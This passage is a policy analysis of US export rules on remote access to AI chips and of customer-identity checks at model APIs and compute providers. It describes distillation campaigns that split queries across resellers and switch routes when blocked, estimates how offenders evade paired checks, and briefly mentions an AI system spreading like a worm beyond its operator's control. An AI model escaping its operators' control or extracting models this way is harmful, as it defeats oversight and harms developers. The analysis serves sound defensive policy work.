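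A customer also counts as restricted if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a listed country. The rule would therefore cover Apex, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary. This test is more useful for finding a foreign laboratory than the 25% ownership rule in US banking. Under that rule banks identify individual people, so Apex might have satisfied a bank by naming one manager.

A company with a large Chinese shareholder but no Chinese parent is less clear-cut. The provider has to look into the shareholding, but it needs a licence only if the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a listed country. A laboratory that really moved its headquarters to Singapore and had no parent elsewhere would appear to fall outside the test. The rule also covers computing power supplied indirectly, or "for" a restricted company, so a provider can't avoid it by selling through a Singaporean reseller.

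**Linked data centres.** The limit of 12,000,000 TPP, the export-control measure of chip power, applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A company therefore can't stay below the limit by dividing a large cluster among several linked buildings.

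The knowledge standard and the linking rule work well together when one company owns all the buildings, but much less well when a customer rents from several unrelated companies and connects the sites itself. Each provider might supply 700 H100s and see no link to the others. If the customer trained one model across all the sites, a regulator could argue that the sites were working as a whole, but perhaps no provider would know enough to need a licence.

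Operators also have to know whose computing power to add together. BIS describes the restricted use as access for "an entity" in one place and as supply to "companies" in another. Ten Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would put a data centre over the limit if counted together, but not if counted separately. Morrison Foerster describes the total as an aggregate and advises operators to consider keeping restricted customers' computing power separate from the rest.

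The licence requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people. BIS reasoned that shops and social media companies don't pose the same threat when they use chips for this purpose. The exemption could matter a great deal to a company such as ByteDance, which needs recommendations for TikTok and also develops language models.

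It also requires a provider to know what the chips are doing, and in practice the provider would have to rely largely on what the customer declares. The published tests of workload classifiers did not show that a provider could tell when a cluster used for recommender systems had started training a language model at night.

A data centre that was already supplying restricted customers above the limit can continue while it seeks a licence. It must have one by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, or "face future export restrictions". The threat is effective because a data centre that can't buy the next generation of chips soon becomes uncompetitive. But 90 days is long enough for a customer to complete a 60-day training run.

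The second part of the rule applies regardless of who the data centre's customers are. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. The licence requirement lets officials question a buyer before the chips arrive, which is easier than recovering them later. BIS has also threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against governments that tolerate evasion.

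Companies reacted quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite a report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they couldn't deliver existing orders. Some data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had suspended loans for related projects. These early reports don't show how much of the reaction was due to the customer check and how much to the new licences for South-East Asia, but they suggest that controlling chip supply gives the US considerable influence over companies outside its territory.

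BIS will have to decide how to apply the unclear parts of a rule that, according to its press release, was written by the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, had never seen this happen before. Companies can send comments until 19 January 2027.

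### How much computing power the threshold allows

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (989 × 16). The limit of 12,000,000 TPP therefore equals about 760 H100s.

The time such a cluster would need for a training run depends on its speed. Dividing the limit by 16 bits gives a peak speed of 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17, operations per second. At 40% utilisation, the cluster would perform 3 × 10^17 operations a second, or 2.6 × 10^22 a day. The calculation is the same for any chip whose TPP is based on 16-bit numbers, because a data centre with faster chips reaches the limit with fewer of them.

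Developers can also train with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. Its TPP stays the same because TPP is speed multiplied by bit length. The table uses 40% utilisation for both, though a developer may not reach that with 8-bit numbers.

| Total FLOP | Example | Time with 16-bit numbers | Time with 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | Biological threshold in the revoked 2023 order | 4 days | 2 days |
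| 5 × 10^23 | Covenant-72B | 19 days | 10 days |
| 10^25 | Lower of the two general thresholds that Hooker examined | 386 days | 193 days |
| 10^26 | Threshold in the revoked 2023 order | 10.6 years | 5.3 years |

A restricted customer just below the limit would need over a year and about $14 million, at $2 per chip-hour, to reach 10^25 operations with 16-bit numbers. The model would probably be far behind the frontier by then. Egan and Heim's example of a frontier run needed 48,000 H100s, more than 60 times as many as the limit allows.

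The limit is low enough to cover much more than frontier training. BIS wants to restrict both training and running advanced models, and 760 H100s could run about 30 copies of Kimi K3 at 24 chips each. The largest known rentals far exceed the limit. Tencent's arrangement in Indonesia, with 6,000 GB300 chips, is at least 15 times the limit.

The rule is more permissive than Egan and Heim's scheme in that it ignores how long a customer rents a cluster. Their scheme would have added up the customer's chip-hours, so a small cluster would eventually have reached the threshold. Because the rule measures only the cluster's size, in TPP, a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s for five years without ever needing a licence, even though it could reach 10^25 operations in about 14 months.

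The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 included a somewhat higher figure for a related purpose. Its exemption for small amounts would have let exporters send most buyers up to 26,900,000 TPP of chips each year (Faegre Drinker, 2025), or about 1,700 H100s. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the earlier one limited annual chip shipments to each recipient and the new one limits computing power supplied to companies from listed countries. The US never enforced the Diffusion Rule, and the November rule formally repeals it.

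The repeal also removed the Diffusion Rule's export-control category for model weights. Five months after Commerce had treated queries to two models as exports, the US no longer had a published control even on the weights of advanced models, though it could still send another private letter.

### Whether model access counts as computing power

A data centre covered by the November rule might rent out chips, sell access to a model that runs on them, or do both. BIS refers to giving a restricted company "direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power". A Chinese company that queries a model has someone else's chips do work for it, which could count as indirect access. It could equally be argued that the company is buying answers and has no control over the computing power. Heim and colleagues drew a similar line when they excluded services that only provide a ready-made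 model.

The likely result depends on the arrangement:

| Arrangement outside the US, above the limit | Does the data centre need a licence? |
|---|---|
| A Chinese company rents chips to train a model | Yes |
| A Chinese company rents chips and sells access to its own model to customers elsewhere | Yes, because the company is still the one renting the chips |
| A Norwegian host runs a Chinese open-weight model for Norwegian customers | No, because neither the host nor its customers are restricted |
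| A Norwegian host reserves a block of chips to run a model for one Chinese company | Probably, because the customer has the whole block to itself |
| A Norwegian host sells queries to a Chinese company from chips it shares with other customers | Unclear |

These are inferences from the rule's stated purpose and wording, not official answers. BIS's older view that using software remotely isn't an export supports excluding ordinary queries from the rule. But that view doesn't settle the matter, because it concerned what the user receives, while the new rule is about how a data centre uses its chips.

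The question makes no practical difference to most API customers, because they would never come near the limit. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of 760 H100s could produce about 1.5 million tokens per second from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. The three alleged distillers of Anthropic's models collected about 16 million exchanges. If we guess that each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, the cluster could have produced them all in about six hours, or in two and a half days if inference used the chips a tenth as efficiently.

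The November rule could therefore stop a laboratory from renting the chips to train on Claude's answers, but it wouldn't require anyone to check who was collecting the answers. To cover the customers collecting them, the government would need a rule based on what the model can do or who is asking, as in June.

### The 2024 proposal and the bill in Congress

Before the November rule, Commerce had proposed a broader identity check on cloud customers. The proposal, published in January 2024, would have required American cloud companies to identify all their foreign customers and those customers' beneficial owners, and to ensure that foreign resellers did the same. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

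Unlike the November rule, the proposal covered American cloud companies directly, including their data centres in the US, and required an identity check for every foreign customer, however little they rented. It could have applied to someone renting an ordinary server for hacking as well as a laboratory training a model. It would also have burdened far more harmless customers.

Commerce had not finalized the proposal when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. That order had called for the training reports, but the identity check came from a separate 2021 order. The November rule amends only the export regulations and doesn't revive either part of the proposal.

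Congress could give BIS clearer authority through the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would amend the 2018 export-control law so that BIS could regulate remote access to controlled items directly, instead of only controlling where the chips go. This could extend controls to Chinese companies using chips inside the US. Mayer Brown argues that the bill weakens the case for the June order, because Congress would have no need to grant this power if Commerce already had it. The government could answer that lawmakers sometimes pass a bill just to clarify powers an agency already has.

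The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, and Nanos and colleagues still listed it as pending on 4 December. If the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

Commerce has also made customer checks a condition of selling certain chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for exports to China and Macau of certain chips about as powerful as Nvidia's H200. One condition for approval is that the Chinese buyer has KYC procedures to screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use.

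Officials can insist on this condition because the buyer wants the chips. But once the chips are in China, the US must rely on a Chinese company to check other Chinese companies, and has few ways to verify those checks. If the US discovers a violation, it can refuse the next licence. A data centre in a friendly country is easier to inspect. It is therefore odd that the US would sell a chip to a company in China on this condition while restricting the same company's access to similar chips in Norway. BIS could resolve some of this inconsistency through its licensing decisions, since it reviews both kinds of application individually.

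Neither the June order, the November rule nor the EU's AI Act requires model providers to verify all their users. The AI Act requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce serious risks, but lets them decide whether that includes checking customers. China goes further at the API checkpoint. Since January 2023, its rules on "deep synthesis" (software that generates text, images, sound or video) have required services to verify users' real identities, for instance through a phone number or identity card. The attacker in the South Korean bank case still used DeepSeek's model, probably through a reseller.

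## Whether the two checks complement or replace each other

A rule on renting clusters, such as the November one, does not cover model queries, and a check on API customers does not cover cluster rentals. How much adding the second check helps depends on whether an offender must pass both, can choose which one to face, or only ever encounters one.

### The case for using both

The NSA, CISA and FBI make the official case for joining the checks in a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accuse six Chinese companies, including the three that Anthropic named in February, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly split their requests among the developers' own APIs, cloud companies and resellers so that no single seller would notice the campaign,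 and allegedly used systems that switched routes automatically when one was blocked. The agencies want model providers, cloud platforms and API resellers to compare what they know.

Some details in the warning look wrong. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both were released after that period. The general account is still plausible, since it matches Anthropic's description of accounts spread across several sellers.

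Heim and colleagues give another reason to use both checks. They meant their plan for compute providers to complement rules on AI developers, not replace them, because a compute provider can help enforce rules that apply to others. Suppose a law required every company hosting a powerful open-weight model to verify its users. A host that ignored the law would still need chips, and its compute provider could refuse to supply them. A compute provider could also shut down an AI system that had started to spread like a computer worm, even if its operator had lost control of it.

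This argument is strong because it gives the compute provider a role in preventing small-scale misuse, which a check on frontier training does not address. But it holds only if the provider knows which of its customers host models and those hosts cannot find another supplier.

### When a second check helps

Consider a hypothetical in which the API check stops 50% of the attempts that meet it and the compute check stops 40%. Nobody has measured the real rates. The table shows how many of 100 attempts get through:

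| Offender's position | API check only | Compute check only | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different routes: 80 only query models, 20 only rent clusters | 60 | 92 | 52 |
| Must pass both checks | 50 | 60 | 30 |
| Can choose either route and knows the odds | 100 | 100 | 60 |

When offenders take different routes, each check can stop only those who take the route it covers. The API check stops 40 of the 80 who query models, and the compute check stops 8 of the 20 who rent clusters. Adding the compute check is worthwhile here, but it doesn't stop any of the 40 users who got past the API check.

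If everyone has to pass both checks and the checks make unrelated mistakes, 50% of attempts pass the API check and 60% of those pass the compute check, so 30% pass both. Two mediocre checks together then stop 70% of attempts, as one fairly good check would. Improving either check would stop more. If the API check stopped 90% of attempts, only 6% would pass both.

Offenders who can choose will take the route where they are least likely to be caught. With both checks in place, that is the compute route, where 60% get through. Improving the API check to catch 90% would change nothing, because these offenders never face it. But if a regulator dropped the API check, they would all query a model instead. When offenders can choose, both routes therefore need a check, and any extra money should go to the weaker one.

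Even the 60% figure holds only if an offender gets just one try. If those who fail the API check can then try to rent chips, 50% get through the API check and 60% of the rest get through the rental check, for a total of 80%.

The 30% figure is also unreliable because the two checks may fail for the same reason. Suppose 40 of the 100 offenders have a well-prepared false company that passes both checks every time. If the API check still stops 50% of all offenders and the compute check 40%, the API check must let through 10 of the other 60, and the compute check 20. If the checks' mistakes are independent within this group, about three of the 60 pass both, which brings the total to about 43 instead of 30. The compute check then stops only about 7 of the 50 who passed the API check, compared with 20 if the mistakes were independent across all 100 offenders.

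In the worst case, everyone who passes the API check also passes the compute check, and the second check adds nothing. A regulator can reduce this risk by having the two providers look at different evidence. If both examine the same certificate of incorporation, a convincing fake company will probably pass both checks. An offender has to deceive them in two different ways if one provider traces the company's owners and the other watches for suspicious requests.

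### How this applies to real cases

A company that distills another company's model and then trains its own on rented chips comes closest to having to pass both checks, because it has to get answers from one seller and computing power from another. The agencies allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and US officials had already said that it trained on chips in Thailand.

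But each stage has alternatives. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that a company can buy other people's conversations with a model, which is harder to stop than direct attacks. The buyer may then never go through the API check. If 60% of the distillers stopped by the API check could get their data this way, 80% would complete the first stage, and 48% would get through both stages instead of 30%. A laboratory can also skip distillation and accept a weaker model.

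A distiller needs thousands of API accounts, so if a provider refuses half of its applications, it can submit twice as many. Losing a contract for a large cluster is more serious.

The laboratory may not need a large cluster, however. Suppose it starts with an existing open-weight model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and trains it on 10 billion tokens of distilled answers. At six operations per parameter per token, one pass over the data takes 6 × 10^21 operations. A cluster just below the limit in the November rule could finish in about five and a half hours. Several passes or more elaborate training would take more operations, but still far fewer than 10^26. The two checks therefore work well together only if the laboratory also trains its base model on rented chips. If it downloads the base model instead, stopping it depends almost entirely on the API check.

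Someone who wants help with hacking can either query a closed model or rent compute to host an open-weight one. Renting compute is much easier than in the hypothetical, because no compute check now in force or proposed for frontier training would apply to someone renting 24 chips to run Kimi K3. A strict API check would therefore only make this person settle for a model several months behind the closed ones, and a compute check aimed at frontier training would not hinder them further.

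Even with a better API check, a laboratory that trains a new frontier model without distilling anyone else's may face only the compute check. If it owns its chips, it faces neither check.

### Ansari's conditional substitution principle

Ansari has the most developed account of when a control on one stage of AI can replace a control on another. Ansari compares 20 mechanisms for governing models in use with the hardware-level mechanisms in an earlier paper by Ansari. Nine are "parallel", meaning much the same mechanism exists at both levels. For example, model providers and compute providers can both meter a customer's usage. Three are "layered", meaning the control on the model depends on a control on the hardware. For example, enforcing a rule about where a model may run depends on knowing where the chips are. Of the other eight, seven have no hardware equivalent, and one has an equivalent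 that works too differently to replace it.

The conditional substitution principle applies to the parallel mechanisms. It holds that a regulator gets comparable coverage by applying such a mechanism at either stage, provided that two conditions are met:

- The regulated activity happens mostly at the stage where the regulator applies the mechanism.
- Developers have limited ability to replace training compute with inference compute, or the reverse.

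If either condition fails, the activity can move to the unregulated stage. Ansari argues that the layered mechanisms then matter more, because training and inference both still need hardware.

The first condition makes it unlikely that a regulator could pick just one of the two customer checks, though Ansari's parallel listing of account identity and KYC for compute access might suggest otherwise. If phishing happens almost entirely through queries, verifying people who rent training clusters can't provide comparable coverage. At most, each check might work about equally well on the customers subject to it, which wouldn't make one a substitute for the other.

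The second condition is also doubtful. Ansari argues that developers already get frontier abilities from extra inference, and concludes that both models and hardware need controls when this substitution is possible. The principle is therefore mostly a warning against relying on one stage.

It also concerns which mechanism the regulator chooses, whereas the hypothetical above concerns which route the offender chooses. The options may be interchangeable for one party but not the other. A regulator might find it equally cheap to verify API customers or compute customers, while an offender can use only one of the routes. Conversely, an offender might move easily between routes even though the two checks have little in common.

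It is more useful to think of the two customer checks as layered than as parallel. If regulators want every host of an open-weight model to verify its users, they may need compute providers to find the hosts and cut off those that refuse. The API check would then partly depend on the compute check.

### Sharing warnings

A model provider that bans a group of distillers could warn compute providers about the companies and payment methods involved. A compute provider could tell model providers that it had refused a laboratory with hidden owners. Some sharing already happens in public. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes operations by suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and politically motivated individuals, partly to help other developers recognise similar patterns. But a report covering six months of activity often comes too late to stop a particular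 customer.

Warnings from model providers may be more useful to compute providers than to other model providers. In the earlier example of a model provider with one million customers, fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts belonged to malicious customers. Suppose a compute provider compares those flags with its list of 300 large customers, all of whom have API accounts and three of whom are malicious. The screening system would probably have flagged all three, along with about three innocent customers. Roughly half of these flags would be correct, and a small team could investigate all six. The companies could identify the flagged customers on the compute provider's list with the cryptographic matching that Egan and Heim suggested.

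Banks offer a model for this. They report suspicious activity to a government unit, and these units exchange information across borders through the Egmont Group. Ansari credits this kind of international coordination with keeping banks' controls working when criminals move money abroad. A similar unit for AI could receive warnings from both kinds of provider, so competitors wouldn't have to send them to one another. Ansari also notes that aviation regulators get better reports by separating reporting from legal liability. Separating them would also matter for AI, because a provider that reports a suspicious customer also admits to having accepted that customer.

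In October, Johnson (2026) described a proposal for NIST, the US standards agency, to help companies counter distillation attacks (*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Guidance could at least get providers to record the same details, which would make their records faster to compare.

### Reusing one verification

A company that had passed a thorough check to rent a large cluster could use the result to get access to a restricted model. It would submit its documents only once, and the model provider could rely on an ownership investigation that it could never afford for a single API customer.

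A compute provider should rely less on a customer's API check than an API provider relies on a compute check, because a check that costs less than $2 is not enough to justify renting someone 48,000 chips.

Reusing an approval also creates the correlated failures described above, because a fake company that deceives the first provider also gets past the second. In the hypothetical, if the compute provider accepted the API provider's approval, 50% of offenders would get through instead of 30%. Providers could limit the damage by reusing the documents but continuing to monitor the customer separately.

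Sharing refusals doesn't have this drawback. An offender who fails at the API could no longer try again at a compute provider under the same name, so the share of offenders getting through in the two-route example would fall from 80% to 60%. But offenders can change their names, and an innocent customer refused by mistake would be refused by every provider.

### Finding unregistered hosts

If governments required model hosts to register, a compute provider could look for customers whose chips send a steady stream of answers to many internet addresses, then check whether those customers had registered. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that, for frontier training, providers link their usage logs to verified identities and let regulators inspect both. Similar records could help find large hosts.

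The method would work best on a business with a lot of public traffic. Someone who runs Kimi K3 on 24 chips for their own use sends answers to almost no one else, so their traffic would look unremarkable. An unofficial reseller of Claude is even harder to find this way. It forwards requests to someone else's model and can run on ordinary servers, so compute records wouldn't reveal the proxy services in Anthropic's case.

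Providers might instead look for unusually heavy use. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests that this could work for tasks that benefit greatly from extra inference and are open to misuse, such as finding flaws in code. But according to the paper, such use probably won't stand out from ordinary customers' activity, particularly as more businesses run models for long periods. A legitimate security company's use would also look much like a criminal group's.

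A register would be most useful for checking commercial hosts that want to stay in business. These hosts have a reason to comply if their compute provider can cut them off, and the provider can ask whether a host has registered without reading requests from the host's customers.

### What joining the checks would cost

A joined record could expose private information by showing both what a customer asked a model and what they were building. It might reveal a company's new product or security weakness, or link a person's private questions to their verified identity in more than one company's files. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* reports an objection that KYC for cloud customers already conflicts with privacy rules, and questions whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable.

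Sharing records internationally adds to the problem. Ansari notes that a user in one country may send a query to a company based in another, which runs it in a data centre in a third. Each country may have its own rules about who can see the record. Sharing only confirmed cases involving large compute customers would affect far fewer people than combining the records of all API users. It would leave out most small offenders, but the records of large compute customers contain little about them anyway.

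Companies that share information about customers may worry that antitrust regulators will accuse them of agreeing on whom to serve. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that even the perception of this risk can deter cautious companies from sharing. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill meant to reduce the risk.

Legal protection for sharing information matters for joining the two checks. According to the Office of Senator Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), US law protects companies that share information about cyber threats but has no equivalent for AI threats. Schiff's bill would give AI developers an affirmative defence for sharing information in good faith about risks such as model theft and distillation. A company could still be sued and would have to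 show that the defence applied. The summary mentions only developers, so a cloud company that doesn't develop AI might be unsure whether it was covered.

The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, which Representative Latta offered, is worded more broadly. It would exempt any two or more "non-Federal entities" that exchange information in good faith about a covered risk, which would more clearly include a model developer and a compute provider. It would also protect some coordination beyond information sharing, including strategies that involve delay. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defence bill.

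New legislation may not be necessary. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have several ways to work together on safety. ProMarket suggests one of them, a business review letter, in which the Justice Department gives its view of a proposed arrangement before it begins. This seems well suited to a narrow exchange of confirmed warnings, but a general list of customers whom every company agrees to refuse would be harder to justify.

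ProMarket also warns that a group of AI companies formed for defence could become a front for a cartel. The Trump administration raised a similar concern in objecting to a different request, for a broad exemption that would let AI companies coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Sharing warnings about offenders needs much less protection than coordinating a slowdown, so supporters would do better to ask for that protection separately.

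Joint checks could favour the largest companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can match their own model customers with their own compute customers, while smaller providers would have to exchange data with competitors. A start-up might have to reveal its plans to a cloud company that sells a rival model. If that company refused it by mistake and all other providers applied the refusal too, the start-up could lose access to both rented chips and other companies' models.

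A government unit could reduce these problems by matching the records itself and hearing appeals. But it would then hold a list of who was building and using advanced AI, which a government could misuse to target its critics or help favoured companies.

### Where a small regulator should begin

A regulator with few staff can't investigate every customer, so it has to start with the check that covers the harm it most wants to prevent.

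| Main concern | Where to begin | What to add next |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking or biological advice from the best closed models | Developers' checks on customers who want restricted capabilities | Rules for resellers |
| Fraud on a large scale | Account linking and monitoring by model providers | Reports from banks and other victims |
| An unknown laboratory training a frontier model | The largest compute contracts | Chip sales and data centres that companies own |
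| Distillation by foreign laboratories | Account linking by model providers and resellers | Warnings to compute providers |
| Misuse of open-weight models | Large commercial hosts | Better protection for likely victims |

For hacking with closed models, developers would verify users and the regulator would audit the developers' checks. The regulator could test whether a fake company can get access to a restricted model, and whether the developer notices when a verified customer attacks a system it has no permission to test. The regulator would next audit cloud companies that sell other developers' models. Ansari rates account identity as a main tool for both national regulators and these cloud marketplaces.

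A regulator worried about unknown frontier laboratories should start with the largest compute contracts, which are few enough for a small team to examine. To prevent distillation, the API check should come first because it can protect a model's answers, even from laboratories that train on their own chips.

Regulators may not have to choose between the two checks if they keep the compute threshold high. Suppose a regulator has ten investigators who each work 1,800 hours a year, or 18,000 hours in total. The week-long investigations of 300 large compute customers described earlier would take 12,000 hours. That would leave 6,000 hours for auditing model developers, or 1,000 hours each if there are six.

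If the regulator lowered the threshold to 750 chips and found 3,000 customers, the same team could investigate only 450 of them in a year, even if it did nothing else. The lower threshold might still be worthwhile for enforcing export controls, since the regulator could concentrate on customers with signs of foreign ownership.
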